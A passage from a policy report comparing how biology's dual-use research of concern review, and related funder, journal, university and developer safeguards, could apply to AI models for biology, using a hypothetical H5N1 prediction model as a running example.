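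This comes fairly close to a DURC review for AI. Applicants must answer the questions before the work begins to get funding, and a model or dataset can raise a concern even if no organism is involved. Because the AI Act exempts research, the grant application may be the more important checkpoint for a university team. Like other funding rules, however, the requirement doesn't apply to projects that a company or university pays for itself.

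Switzerland relies on professional duty. A 2021 code of conduct from the country's academies, universities, science foundation and innovation agency obliges researchers to "proactively recognize and consider possible harms and risks" in their work, especially in DURC. The duty applies to researchers in general, including computer scientists, but the sentence names no committee and sets no point at which researchers must consider the risks.

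China has one compulsory ethics review system for the life sciences and AI. Its trial *Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review* took effect in December 2023 and apply to universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies. An organization that works in the life sciences, medicine or AI must set up an ethics committee if its research touches on ethically sensitive areas. The measures cover research on people and laboratory animals, and other research that may create ethical risks for health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. The committee must approve a project before it starts.

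The Chinese measures combine a general test of risk with a list of seven kinds of research that need a second review by outside experts after the committee has approved them. These include developing algorithms that can mobilize public opinion, developing highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings where safety or health is at stake, and synthesizing new species that could have a major effect on human health, values or the environment.

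That list includes biological items and AI items, but none that clearly covers AI models for biology. The H5N1 model would probably not need the second review, because it is neither a new species nor a tool for swaying the public. The organization's own committee could still review it as a risk to health. The list also covers concerns that the DURC policies do not, such as political influence and experiments on human embryos.

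Even so, the measures cover companies, apply before research begins, and allow one committee to examine both the software and the biology. These features have been hard to combine in American proposals. The committees may lack the expertise to judge a model's potential for misuse, however, and ethics review covers much besides misuse.

| Feature | WHO framework | Biological Weapons Convention mechanism | UK genetic modification rules | EU research grants | China's 2023 measures |
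|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope test | Health-related life-sciences research open to misuse, including where it meets AI | Scientific fields relevant to the treaty | Genetic modification | Funded research in any field with a risk of misuse | Research in any field with ethical risks, and a list of seven kinds |
| Trigger | A new project, then regular reassessment | The choice of a topic | A plan to modify an organism | A grant application | A plan to start a project |
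| Reviewer | The scientist, institution, funder and publisher | A Review Group and a Reporting Committee | An internal committee and the regulator | The European Commission's ethics appraisal | An ethics committee, and outside experts for listed research |
| Mitigation plan | Safer methods, training and limits on publication | None for projects; reports to governments | Safeguards based on a risk assessment | Safeguards, possibly with an ethics adviser, security officer or board | Changes that the committee requires |
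| Enforcement lever | None | None | National law | Control over the grant | Administrative penalties |
| Would it cover the H5N1 model? | Yes, as advice | Only as an example in a report | Only once someone makes a mutant virus | Probably, if the EU funds it | Probably, in the committee's own review |
| Adoption status | Adopted as voluntary guidance | Proposed only | Adopted as a binding condition | Adopted as a binding condition | Adopted as a binding condition |

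## What universities, journals and model developers have taken up

Universities, journals and developers can review biological AI models without waiting for a law or a grant condition. Some journals and developers have adopted safeguards, most of which apply when a paper or model is nearly ready for release. Universities could review work earlier, but their review questions are still mostly about organisms.

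### The questions universities ask

On the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *PI Assessment Form for Category 1 (DURC) or Category 2 (PEPP) Research*, scientists must answer, "Does the project use and/or create a Pathogen with Pandemic Potential (PPP)?" They then list the agents and select the outcomes they expect. The team with the H5N1 bird flu model could answer no to the question about PPPs.

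At Brown University, the same team might not have to complete a self-assessment, because only investigators who work with select agents or possible pandemic pathogens must do so. The Medical University of South Carolina reviews research regardless of who funds it, but its *Dual Use Research of Concern (DURC)/Institutional Review Entity (IRE)* policy also covers only the agents and toxins in the two federal categories.

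Investigators at Southern Illinois University must check every proposal for outside funding against eight questions and record on an internal checklist whether the DURC rules apply. Modelers who apply for outside funding therefore have to consider at least once whether the rules cover their work. But the university took its questions from federal guidelines, so they probably describe laboratory results.

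Few if any universities appear to ask directly about AI models, although many of their forms are internal and some may include such a question. Universities could have adapted a question from section 6.2.2 of the 2024 policy, and they have another chance to add one as they prepare for the 2026 policy.

According to Brown's procedure, a project may lose its status as "fundamental research" and become subject to US export controls if its risk mitigation plan limits the release of results. Some foreign researchers might then need a license to see the restricted information. The procedure covers laboratory research under the DURC policy, but the H5N1 team's own foreign members might face the same problem if a committee told the team to share its model only with vetted users.

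Lawrence Livermore, a government laboratory, is the clearest case of an institution extending its review. It already reviewed experiments for DURC and pandemic pathogens, and Jim Brase, who works there, told the April 2025 workshop on publishing computational biology that it was extending those reviews to computational research, according to the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025). Most of the laboratory's projects combine experiments and computation, so its reviewers are already familiar with the scientists involved. But Brase said the laboratory lacked the tools and policies to decide consistently which data and models to release.

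Speakers at the workshop disagreed about who should make these judgments. Girish Patangay of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, which funds and builds biological models, thought researchers understood their own models better than funders did. Michael Imperiale, a virologist at the University of Michigan, replied that scientists know their work but often don't know its risks. He had never heard of the Biological Weapons Convention before he joined the NSABB. Brase added that government funders may lack the expertise to write guidance and will look to research institutions for it.

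### Journals and preprint servers

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM), which publishes the *Journal of Virology*, has one of the more developed systems for checking manuscripts. According to *Biorisk Management Case Study*, software searches each submission for worrying words and phrases, including the names of select agents, and staff also go through a set of questions about misuse. If either check raises a concern, the editor-in-chief looks at the paper and may send it to a committee that includes current and former NSABB members.

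This system would probably catch a paper on the H5N1 model, because the paper would name the virus. It could easily miss a paper that describes a general protein-design tool without mentioning a pathogen. The manual questions might flag it, but only if the person answering them understood what the tool could do.

ASM set up the committee after the dispute over H5N1 research in 2011 and 2012. Imperiale told the workshop that ASM had asked some authors for changes but had never rejected a paper over biosafety or biosecurity. He did not say how many papers the committee had reviewed, so it is unclear whether it sees many harmless papers or very few papers.

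Imperiale nonetheless thought that publication was "way too late" to stop dangerous work, and that most people who review papers for such risks do not know what to look for. Authors who dislike one journal's conditions can also try another. Richard Sever of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Press agreed that the analysis should start much earlier, ideally with the funder.

The preprint servers bioRxiv and medRxiv, where scientists post papers before peer review, screen submissions for dangerous material and give the riskier ones more scrutiny, though their checks are much looser than a journal's. Sever said the servers needed more resources and a better way of knowing what to worry about. At Dryad, a repository for research data, human curators check every submission for private or sensitive material. If they decide against publishing a dataset, they direct its authors to a repository with tighter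 access. They could do the same with a table of flu mutations if they recognized the risk.

Conferences on AI and biology may not do even this much. IEEE's *Call for Papers* for a 2026 workshop on cyberbiosecurity invited research on attacks against biological AI models and on managing hazardous information. Its submission policies covered originality, anonymity and preprints but did not mention a security review. The submission instructions for GenBio Workshop's *The 2026 workshop on Generative and Agentic AI for Biology* (2026) did not mention one either, although safety was among the workshop's topics. Organizers may have checked papers informally, but authors had no notice of a process like the ethics review at NeurIPS.

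### Leaving sensitive data with a third party

An editor worried that a paper could be misused often has to choose between cutting details that other scientists need and publishing them for everyone. In October 2025 the journal *Science* used a different arrangement for a paper by Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues on AI-designed proteins and nucleic acid synthesis screening. The findings are public, but the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, holds the sensitive data and some of the code. Researchers who want this material must tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they plan to do with it, and the conditions are stricter for more hazardous files.

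This arrangement gives a single paper the kind of managed access that other groups have proposed for whole classes of models. It also takes the decision about each user away from the authors, who may be too busy to vet strangers or too eager to see others build on their work. But the authors and the journal adopted it voluntarily, and other teams with similar papers are not required to do the same.

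Granting access on request suits data that only a few specialists need, but a popular design tool could attract thousands of requests. Brase warned the workshop that once anyone has a copy, "it's out of your control". At the same workshop, according to the National Academies, James Diggans of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium said the field needed more formal norms for deciding which information is a significant hazard. Without them, two journals could treat the same dataset differently.

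### How many papers a reviewer would have to read

*The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, a preprint posted in May 2026, gives a rough idea of how much work a wider review at publication might involve. Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of 52,713 bioRxiv preprints from 2024 and 2025 for policy terms and the names of dangerous agents and technical methods, and 2,361 (4.5%) matched. They then used a language model, GPT-4.1, to score the 1,000 most recent matches.

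The model scored each paper three times on nine DURC criteria, three criteria for pandemic pathogens and five criteria for other sensitive details, such as production methods. Scores ran from 0 to 5, and Sharma and colleagues flagged a paper if its average on any criterion was at least 3, meaning "moderate" evidence of concern.

| Group of criteria | Papers flagged at a score of 3 or more, out of 1,000 |
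|---|---|
| DURC | 114 (11.4%) |
| Pandemic pathogens | 142 (14.2%) |
| Other sensitive details | 53 (5.3%) |
| Any of the 17 criteria | 232 (23.2%) |

The most common DURC flags were for changes in the species a pathogen can infect (3.5%) and in the tissues it infects (3.1%). Sharma and colleagues give no totals for stricter thresholds, but their graph of the nine DURC criteria shows the number of papers falling steeply above a score of 3, so reviewing only papers that score 4 or 5 would leave far fewer to read.

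These percentages apply to papers that had already passed the keyword search, not to bioRxiv as a whole. If the 1,000 papers were typical of the 2,361, the model would have flagged about 270 for DURC over the two years (0.5% of all the preprints), or about 135 a year. Using all 17 criteria would roughly double that to about 275 a year, or five a week. If people read every paper that passed the keyword search, they would have about 23 a week.

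A small team of specialists could manage five papers a week from bioRxiv, which is only one server, but that is far more than existing committees handle. Germany's local committees together reported an average of at least 15 cases a year.

The estimate depends heavily on the language model used. A second model scored the same 1,000 papers, and its average was about a sixth of GPT-4.1's. GPT-4.1's scores also varied across its three runs. Agreement between runs reached the usual minimum for tentative conclusions on only eight of the 17 criteria, and did not reach the level considered reliable on any. Sharma and colleagues did not have human experts check the scores on a large scale, so nobody knows how many of the flagged papers would have concerned a DURC committee.

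Many would probably have passed. In one example written to guide the model, Sharma and colleagues scored a study that compares how well H5N1 strains from people, cattle and a mountain lion spread among hamsters. They gave it 4 out of 5 for both host range and airborne spread, and 3 for enhancing a pathogen, although its title describes a comparison of existing strains. Health agencies need comparisons of this kind. Experts can use such scores to decide which papers to read first, but the scores cannot replace their judgment.

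For AI research, the estimate could also be too low. The keyword search would miss a paper on a powerful design tool if its abstract named no agent, method or policy term on the list. Sharma and colleagues did not examine full papers or code, and for a model, the code and weights matter more than the abstract. To review AI models, a server would therefore need another way to find them. One of the preprint's proposals, checkboxes for authors to declare possible DURC, might help if one box covered models.

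### The protein designers' promises

Some developers have made commitments that apply before anyone submits a paper. In March 2024, scientists published *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI*, which came out of an AI safety meeting held by the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design in October 2023. More than 100 senior scientists from over 20 countries had signed when UW Medicine announced the statement in *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development*, and there were 186 signatories by April 2025. They include the Nobel laureates in chemistry David Baker and Frances Arnold. GeekWire reported that no Google DeepMind researchers were among the early signatories, but two had joined by 2025.

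The signatories made ten commitments. Among other things, they promised to:

- refrain from research that is likely to cause overall harm or enable misuse;
- buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders, and help to improve the screening;
- keep evaluating their software and deal with any meaningful risks;
- discuss the field's risks at regular, secure meetings;
- report worrying research practices.

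Suggested ways to keep the third commitment include testing systems before release and limiting access to a system if its developers cannot resolve a meaningful risk. But the scientists favor openness by default. They think the benefits of current tools far outweigh the risks, and warn against using exaggerated risks as an excuse to restrict science. *AI and biosecurity* (2024) calls the commitments a crucial first step.

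Signatories carry out the statement's promises in whatever ways they find appropriate. No committee checks their decisions, and the statement sets no penalty. The H5N1 team's leader could therefore sign it and still publish the full model after deciding that its risks were not "meaningful". Signing does not imply an employer's endorsement, so the statement does not bind signatories' universities or companies.

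Nobody seems to have published a check on whether the signatories have kept their commitments. The promise about buying DNA would be the easiest to verify, since purchases leave records. Under the November 2026 screening policy, it is also becoming a condition of federal funding for scientists in the United States. The promise to evaluate software is harder to check without an agreed test. In January 2025 some of the field's experts met again to build on the commitments, and their *Responsible Biodesign Workshop* report recommends actions for scientists, policymakers and funders.

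### Developers who judge their own models

A few developers have published their reasons for thinking a model is safe. The paper on *Protein Set Transformer*, a model of virus proteins, rates the model's risk as low, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in its training data infect humans. In *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale*, the developers of two other models acknowledge training them on human pathogens. They argue that these models are less risky than the Evo genome models because they analyze sequences and were not built to write new ones.

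Other scientists can at least examine these arguments, which they can't do for most DURC decisions. However, the second argument is incomplete. The examples in the 2024 US guidance were tools that predict which changes would make a pathogen more dangerous, and a model can help with prediction without writing anything new. An outside reviewer would probably have asked about this.

The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative decided, with help from outside experts, to build one risk management framework for all its biological models. Patangay said the organization was new to the subject and had struggled to find guidance.

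### The viruses missing from Evo

Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025) describes Evo 2, a model trained on the DNA of more than 100,000 species. Before training it, its developers excluded pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms from the data, and they said that Evo 2 would not give productive answers about them. They then published the model's weights, code and training data. Two of the project's leaders, Patrick Hsu and Brian Hie, had signed the protein designers' commitments.

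This timing is unusual because a decision about training data comes at the stage when a DURC committee would review an experiment. But the developers decided for themselves, with no committee to tell them which viruses to leave out or whether leaving them out was enough.

Later tests suggest that leaving data out of Evo 2's training helps less than its developers hoped. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) found that the omission gives only limited protection against people who can modify the model. They could not determine how well Evo 2 would have performed with nothing left out, because no such version exists.

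Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, addressed that question with a different family of models. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, they trained versions of the protein model ESM-2 with and without virus proteins in the training data. Oliver Crook, one of the senior researchers, had earlier proposed committees and checklists for biological AI.

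Leaving the virus proteins out of the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses but barely affected their performance on other tasks. Performance on virus tasks fell most in the largest models, which is encouraging because developers keep building larger ones. However, the drop was uneven across virus families, and further training on the missing proteins restored the lost performance. The cost of this training rose with model size but was low even for the largest model tested.

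Vaccine researchers can also restore the missing abilities, which reduces the harm to legitimate work. Leaving out data is an easy precaution for a developer who has already decided to publish the weights, but it would be a poor reason for a review committee to approve releasing a model it otherwise considered too dangerous.

| Feature | ASM's journals | The *Science* arrangement | Protein designers' commitments | Evo 2's data exclusion |
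|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope test | Manuscripts with worrying terms or potential for misuse | Sensitive data and code from one paper | AI tools for protein design | Pathogens of humans and other complex organisms |
| Trigger | Submission of a manuscript | A researcher's request for access | Development and planned release of software | The choice of training data |
| Reviewer | Staff, the editor-in-chief and possibly a committee | IBBIS | Each signatory | The developers |
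| Mitigation plan | Changes to the manuscript | Checks on users and conditions of use | Testing, limits on release and screened DNA | Leaving data out before training |
| Enforcement lever | Refusal to publish | Refusal of access | None | None |
| Adoption status | Adopted as a binding condition of publication | Adopted as a binding condition of access | Adopted as voluntary guidance | Adopted as voluntary guidance, by one developer |

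## Whether the life-sciences record supports copying the system

Anyone who proposes DURC review for AI assumes that it works well enough in biology to imitate. There is little public evidence for this. Reviewers have changed or stopped a handful of the riskiest projects, but nobody has shown that doing so prevented any misuse.

### The H5N1 papers

The case that most shaped the system began before the first DURC policy existed. NIH had funded research at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and at Erasmus University in the Netherlands on how H5N1 bird flu might come to spread between mammals. Both teams altered the virus until it could pass through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble those of humans. H5N1 rarely infected people, but according to the Congressional Research Service, scientists estimated that it killed about 60% of those who caught it.

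In 2011 the NSABB read the two manuscripts and recommended against publishing them as they stood. Carrie Wolinetz, who once ran the NIH's science policy office, called the recommendation unprecedented in her testimony to a Senate committee, *Oversight of U.S. Taxpayer Funded High-Risk Virus Research* (2024). Joe Lieberman, who chaired the same committee in 2012, feared that the papers would give attackers a blueprint for a weapon. The board reversed its recommendation after seeing revised manuscripts, and *Science* and *Nature* published the papers in 2012.

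It is hard to say whether the board was right the first time or the second. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) reviewed articles and reports on experiments of this kind. According to two of these sources, the ferret studies were valuable because they identified mutations that could help H5N1 spread among people, which is useful to anyone monitoring wild strains. According to others, such research had not led directly to any vaccine or treatment. None of the sources identified an outbreak that had definitely resulted from it, although one of the eight experts interviewed for the report was convinced that COVID-19 had.

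The case is more instructive about timing. When the NSABB read the manuscripts, the teams had already made the viruses, and the board could only advise the authors and journals. Wolinetz recalls that the argument in 2012 was mainly about publication. It did not turn to whether anyone should do the experiments until 2014, after a series of accidents in federal laboratories. By then, the health department had begun to review H5N1 proposals of this type before funding them. Most of the early proposals for AI start review when a paper is ready, as the board did in 2011.

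### What officials have counted

Few figures on the system are public. Most of those below come from GAO and from an earlier audit, GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023).

| What officials counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Projects with experiments subject to the 2014 funding pause | 21 |
| NIH proposals and projects using the 15 listed agents, December 2017 to June 2024 | About 200 to 300 a year |
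| Projects that officials identified as DURC | Reported to the White House but not to the public |
| Projects that NIH sent to the health department's pandemic-pathogen review, 2017 to July 2025 | 4 |
| Of those four, projects changed or cut back to make them acceptable | 3 |
| Of those four, projects that received no funding | 1 |
| Proposals that scientists withdrew after a referral | Not published |

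Two of the four projects involved dangerous bird flu viruses. NIH first funded them in 2013 and stopped them during the pause. The department's reviewers let them continue in 2018 with extra reporting. A third project also involved influenza. The reviewers would have accepted it with more safeguards, but NIH instead funded a version that used other methods and created no enhanced pathogen. The fourth, apparently referred after September 2022, received no funding.

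So the review made a difference to every project that reached it, but only four did in more than seven years. It is unclear from the public figures whether that is too few. Hardly any research may have met the definition, or funders may have read it narrowly and kept projects away from the panel. The 200 to 300 NIH projects are a poor comparison because they include any work with a listed agent, and a multi-year project can be counted again each year.

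The best-known dispute about a referral concerns a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit, for research on bat coronaviruses. Scientists working at the Wuhan Institute of Virology inserted spike proteins from eight coronaviruses into another bat virus, and some of the resulting viruses could infect human cells. NIH decided that neither the 2014 pause nor the 2017 rules applied. According to GAO, NIH officials reasoned that nobody had shown these bat viruses to infect people, and that they did not expect the experiments to make the viruses more dangerous to humans. Critics think the department should have reviewed the grant. The panel never considered the question because it could review only what a funder sent it.

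### What auditors and practitioners found

GAO judges oversight by five elements: the ability to perform reviews, transparency, technical expertise, independence and the authority to enforce decisions. In 2023 it found that the pandemic-pathogen review fell short on the first two. Funders had to refer research that was "reasonably anticipated" to involve an enhanced pathogen, but the health department had never said how likely this had to be. One expert told GAO that some people would read the phrase as "more likely than not" and others as "certain". NIH officials considered the criteria clear. Yet the NIH institute that funds most of this research had written its own guidance telling staff to refer a project when in doubt.

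The department also kept its reviewers' names and qualifications secret because staff had received threats over their supposed role in gain-of-function research. As a result, the auditors could not assess the reviewers' expertise. GAO thought the department could still describe the group's expertise and explain how it applied its criteria without naming anyone.

The record on enforcement was better. The panel could only make recommendations, but when NIH funded the two bird flu projects, the grant terms matched the panel's advice.

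Three years later GAO reached a similarly mixed conclusion. It found that the health department's procedures for assessing risk were broadly consistent with federal biosafety guidance, but that the department still did not publish the results. Federal agencies tell the White House how many projects involve listed agents, how many may produce a listed effect and how many count as DURC. These totals are not public, although officials at two of the agencies told the auditors they would support releasing general information. Publishing such totals is clearly possible, because the program that regulates select agents publicly reports each year how many restricted experiments it approved and denied. By December 2025 the health department had not carried out GAO's 2023 recommendations.

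The 2017 rules applied to pathogens likely to be both "highly" transmissible and "highly" virulent, and the NSABB warned that this definition could miss other research capable of starting a pandemic. In both 2016 and 2023, the board also recommended that officials look for ways to oversee the riskiest experiments regardless of who funded them.

There is less evidence from the people who do the reviewing. The best recent source is a 2024 workshop that Gillum and colleagues describe in *Politics and the Life Sciences*. Most participants supported the aims of the 2024 policy, and one who had served on an intelligence panel insisted that the threat was real, but many doubted that the policy would reduce it. They expected more paperwork with no money to pay for it, and one predicted that scientists would become "wordsmiths" who learned to word their project descriptions to avoid review. Another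 asked whether anyone was measuring if the rules worked.

The organizers invited these 45 people through professional networks, so their views may not represent the profession. They were also judging a policy that had not yet taken effect. A 2017 NIH consultation gives a more favorable picture of the older rules. According to Wolinetz, it suggested that some institutions were voluntarily considering the risks of research outside the list of 15 agents.

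### What nobody has measured

No one knows how much misuse DURC review has prevented, and it may be impossible to find out. Biological attacks are rare with or without review, so the absence of a known disaster is weak evidence that the system works. If a mitigation plan kept a method out of a paper and a would-be attacker gave up, nobody would hear of it. There is also no record of scientists who considered the seven effects, expected a problem and chose a different experiment, so the small number of referrals is weak evidence that the system fails.

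Officials could more easily test whether several committees agree about the same proposal, or publish how often a plan changes an experiment and how long the process takes. Laboratory accidents are difficult to count because, according to the Congressional Research Service, no single body collects incident reports and some reports never leave the institution.

An AI scheme could easily be more open about its decisions than the life-sciences system has been. Stanford's ethics panel published how many proposals it reviewed in its first year and how many teams it asked to respond, which is more than the public knows about a decade of DURC decisions.

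### Private money

The main argument for copying DURC is that grant terms get people to comply without a new law. The university, not the scientist, is the legal recipient of a grant, and Wolinetz says that universities often treat grant terms as law. The terms can also apply well beyond the funded project. NIH's rules on genetic engineering cover all such research at an institution that receives NIH money for any of it, and funders have required foreign laboratories to accept inspections by American officials with no legal power over them.

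Funders have no leverage over a developer that doesn't want a grant, as Grinbaum and Adomaitis conceded. White House officials told GAO that they aimed the 2017 rules at federally funded research because they understood that federal money paid for most work on enhanced pandemic pathogens. They could not say how much was privately funded. The same assumption would be wrong for the leading general-purpose AI models.

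Supporters of the template can point to the select-agent program, which shows that American biosecurity rules can bind everyone. Since 2003, anyone who wants to keep anthrax or Ebola has had to register, regardless of who funds the work, and violators face fines and criminal penalties. But Congress passed the underlying laws in response to the 2001 anthrax attacks, and it could name the materials it wanted to control. A law on AI models would need to define what it covers just as clearly, and would probably have to pass without an attack to prompt it.

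The funding argument is much stronger for biological AI models, many of which come from academic groups. The university team with the H5N1 bird flu model depends on federal grants as much as any virologist does, so a funder that wanted to review the model could make review a condition of the grant. The obstacle to reviewing such models is that the policies don't cover them.

Strict rules on federal grants could also drive research to less regulated places, as the practitioners in Gillum and colleagues' paper feared. Moving is easier for a modeling team, which can rent computers almost anywhere, than for a virologist, who has to find another high-containment laboratory. Nobody seems to have measured how often either leaves.

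### A short list of agents

According to Wolinetz, defining DURC was the hardest part of creating the system. For years, experts could not agree on a definition that covered the dangerous studies without burdening many harmless ones. They finally compromised on a list of 15 agents and seven effects, which was crude but let a scientist check a study against it in a minute.

AI has no equivalent of biology's list of pathogens. A defender of using the biology policy as a template might answer that biology lost little when the 2024 and 2026 policies went beyond its list, and that the list caused problems. Wolinetz herself thinks it encouraged "checkbox compliance", because people who worked with unlisted pathogens could ignore the policy.

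Lists also go out of date, as the select-agent list did during the pandemic. In April 2021, according to GAO, an official at one institution voluntarily told the government about planned research that could make the COVID-19 virus more dangerous. Seven months later, regulators added certain hybrids of that virus and the original SARS virus to the list. In October 2022, scientists at Boston University described a hybrid of two COVID-19 strains, which the new entry did not cover. Officials had left the COVID-19 virus itself off the list because testing laboratories would have had to report every positive sample, and the law allowed exemptions for only 60 days.

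Broad definitions have not worked well either, as the disagreement over "reasonably anticipated" shows. The 2024 policy counted changing the species or tissues a pathogen can infect as an outcome of concern. A participant in Gillum and colleagues' workshop said that campus scientists did this with low-risk organisms "all the time". A policy for AI research would have the same trouble with definitions and no short list to use instead.

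Part of the old list might still help a committee decide which models to review. A committee cannot easily tell what a model is able to design, but it can ask whether the team trained it on experimental data from a listed virus. This test would cover the H5N1 model and exclude most general tools. It would miss a model that learned something dangerous from harmless-looking data, which may become more common. Wolinetz expects AI to make systems that identify risk by pathogen obsolete sooner.

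### Results that anyone can copy

A reader of the ferret papers still needed the virus, a suitable laboratory and considerable skill to repeat the experiments. Someone who downloads a model's weights has the finished model within minutes. If it is a biological model, the user still has to do the laboratory work, but the design work is already done.

Whether openness is a mistake depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Shevlane and Dafoe start from the fact that a publication can help both. An attacker gains little from a paper if they would have discovered the same thing anyway or cannot use it, while a defender gains a lot if the paper points to a fix that works and that people can adopt quickly. The balance therefore differs from one field to another.

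Openness usually works best in computer security. When a researcher reveals a flaw in a program, its maker can write a patch and send it to every user, and criminals might well have found the flaw anyway. Openness is riskier in biology because a new vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than a patch. Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI researchers had borrowed too readily from the debate over software flaws, and that nobody could assume that publishing AI research favors defenders. They also distinguished papers, which mostly help people skilled enough to rebuild the system, from code and trained models, which also help people without those skills.

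This is a reason not to use one template for all AI research. The H5N1 model poses the same problem as other work in its field, and the caution of DURC review suits it, because an attacker could use its predictions immediately while health agencies would need months to prepare a defense. A new way of finding software bugs may be closer to the security case, where telling the maker first and the public later has worked reasonably well. For forged video, there may be no fix to distribute. A committee that applied biology's rules to all three would probably be too strict with the bug-finding tool and could do little about the video.

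Easy copying makes the decision before release more important, because developers cannot reverse it. One leak or careless release can still defeat advance review. AI developers can also offer a model through an API, an option that the bird flu researchers lacked.

The DURC system has its weakest record in controlling information. In the H5N1 case, the board tried to restrict two papers, but both were published. According to Wolinetz, later discussions generally concluded that authors should explain why the benefits justified the work, because there were too many obstacles to restricting publication. For example, other scientists need the methods to check a result, and open-records laws may force their release. The system has achieved more by reviewing experiments than by trying to restrict publication, but most of the risk from AI models lies in publication.

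### Uncertain uses

A researcher who proposes to alter a flu virus names the virus and the intended change. A review committee would have little to evaluate for a general-purpose AI model, because its developer cannot list everything that millions of users will do with it.

Biologists are uncertain about the risks and benefits of research in their own field. Of the eight experts whom GAO interviewed, seven thought that risky experiments on pathogens had advanced scientific knowledge, but the group split evenly on whether the work had helped to produce vaccines and treatments. The Congressional Research Service reports that some researchers doubt anyone can reliably weigh the risks and benefits, because data are missing and the events have not happened yet. Others answer that people in many fields assess risks with incomplete data. Review committees have had to decide despite this uncertainty.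 Similar uncertainty is not a good reason to exempt AI research from review, but a single review at the start is unlikely to be very precise.

The EcoHealth grant offers a more practical model. The group reported in its second year that it had built hybrids of SARS-like viruses. According to GAO, NIH then made the next year's award conditional on the researchers stopping if the altered viruses grew more than a set amount. Because NIH set this limit in advance, nobody needed to predict the result.

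A funder could set the same kind of condition for the H5N1 model, requiring the team to pause and return to the funder if the model passed a particular test. The condition depends on honest and prompt reporting, as it did for the viruses. It also needs a test that everyone accepts, which is easier to find for a virus's growth than for a model's designs.

### The case for keeping the template

Wolinetz makes the fullest case for the DURC system while admitting most of its faults. In her view, officials designed it to make scientists, institutions and funders consider how someone might misuse a result, rather than to stop experiments, so the number it stopped is the wrong measure. She believes the written policy achieved this after decades of debate had failed to. People who work with dangerous pathogens began to think about the information they were producing, as well as accidents and theft,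 and journals set up their own procedures for checking manuscripts.

This is plausible, and people who build AI for biology could use more of that awareness, as the experience of Urbina and colleagues suggests. But Wolinetz helped run the system she is defending, and nobody surveyed scientists before and after 2012 to see whether their attitudes changed.

The procedure also makes it clear where to report concerns. A virologist with a worrying result knows which committee to tell, the committee knows whom to call at the funding agency, and both can work through questions the government published in 2014, which Wolinetz still considers excellent. Machine learning researchers often have no designated contact if a model worries them. Giving them a contact and a form would cost little, and would be worth doing even if the definition of dangerous AI research remained vague. Reviewing the projects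 would cost more, and biosafety committees already depend on whatever resources their institutions can spare.

Officials can also tighten a policy more easily than Congress can amend a law. NIH has revised its genetic-engineering guidelines dozens of times. The DURC rules first covered 15 agents, and by July 2026 they covered any biological agent and provided for random audits and a possible five-year loss of funding. Officials might strengthen a weak first policy for AI in the same way. But this flexibility also makes a policy less stable, and one presidential order left the 2024 policy in doubt for more than a year.

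Wolinetz's argument also raises a problem for the versions of DURC review that governments have so far offered to AI researchers. She says the new awareness came about because people had to comply, whereas the 2024 advice on computational models recommended the same reflection without requiring anything.
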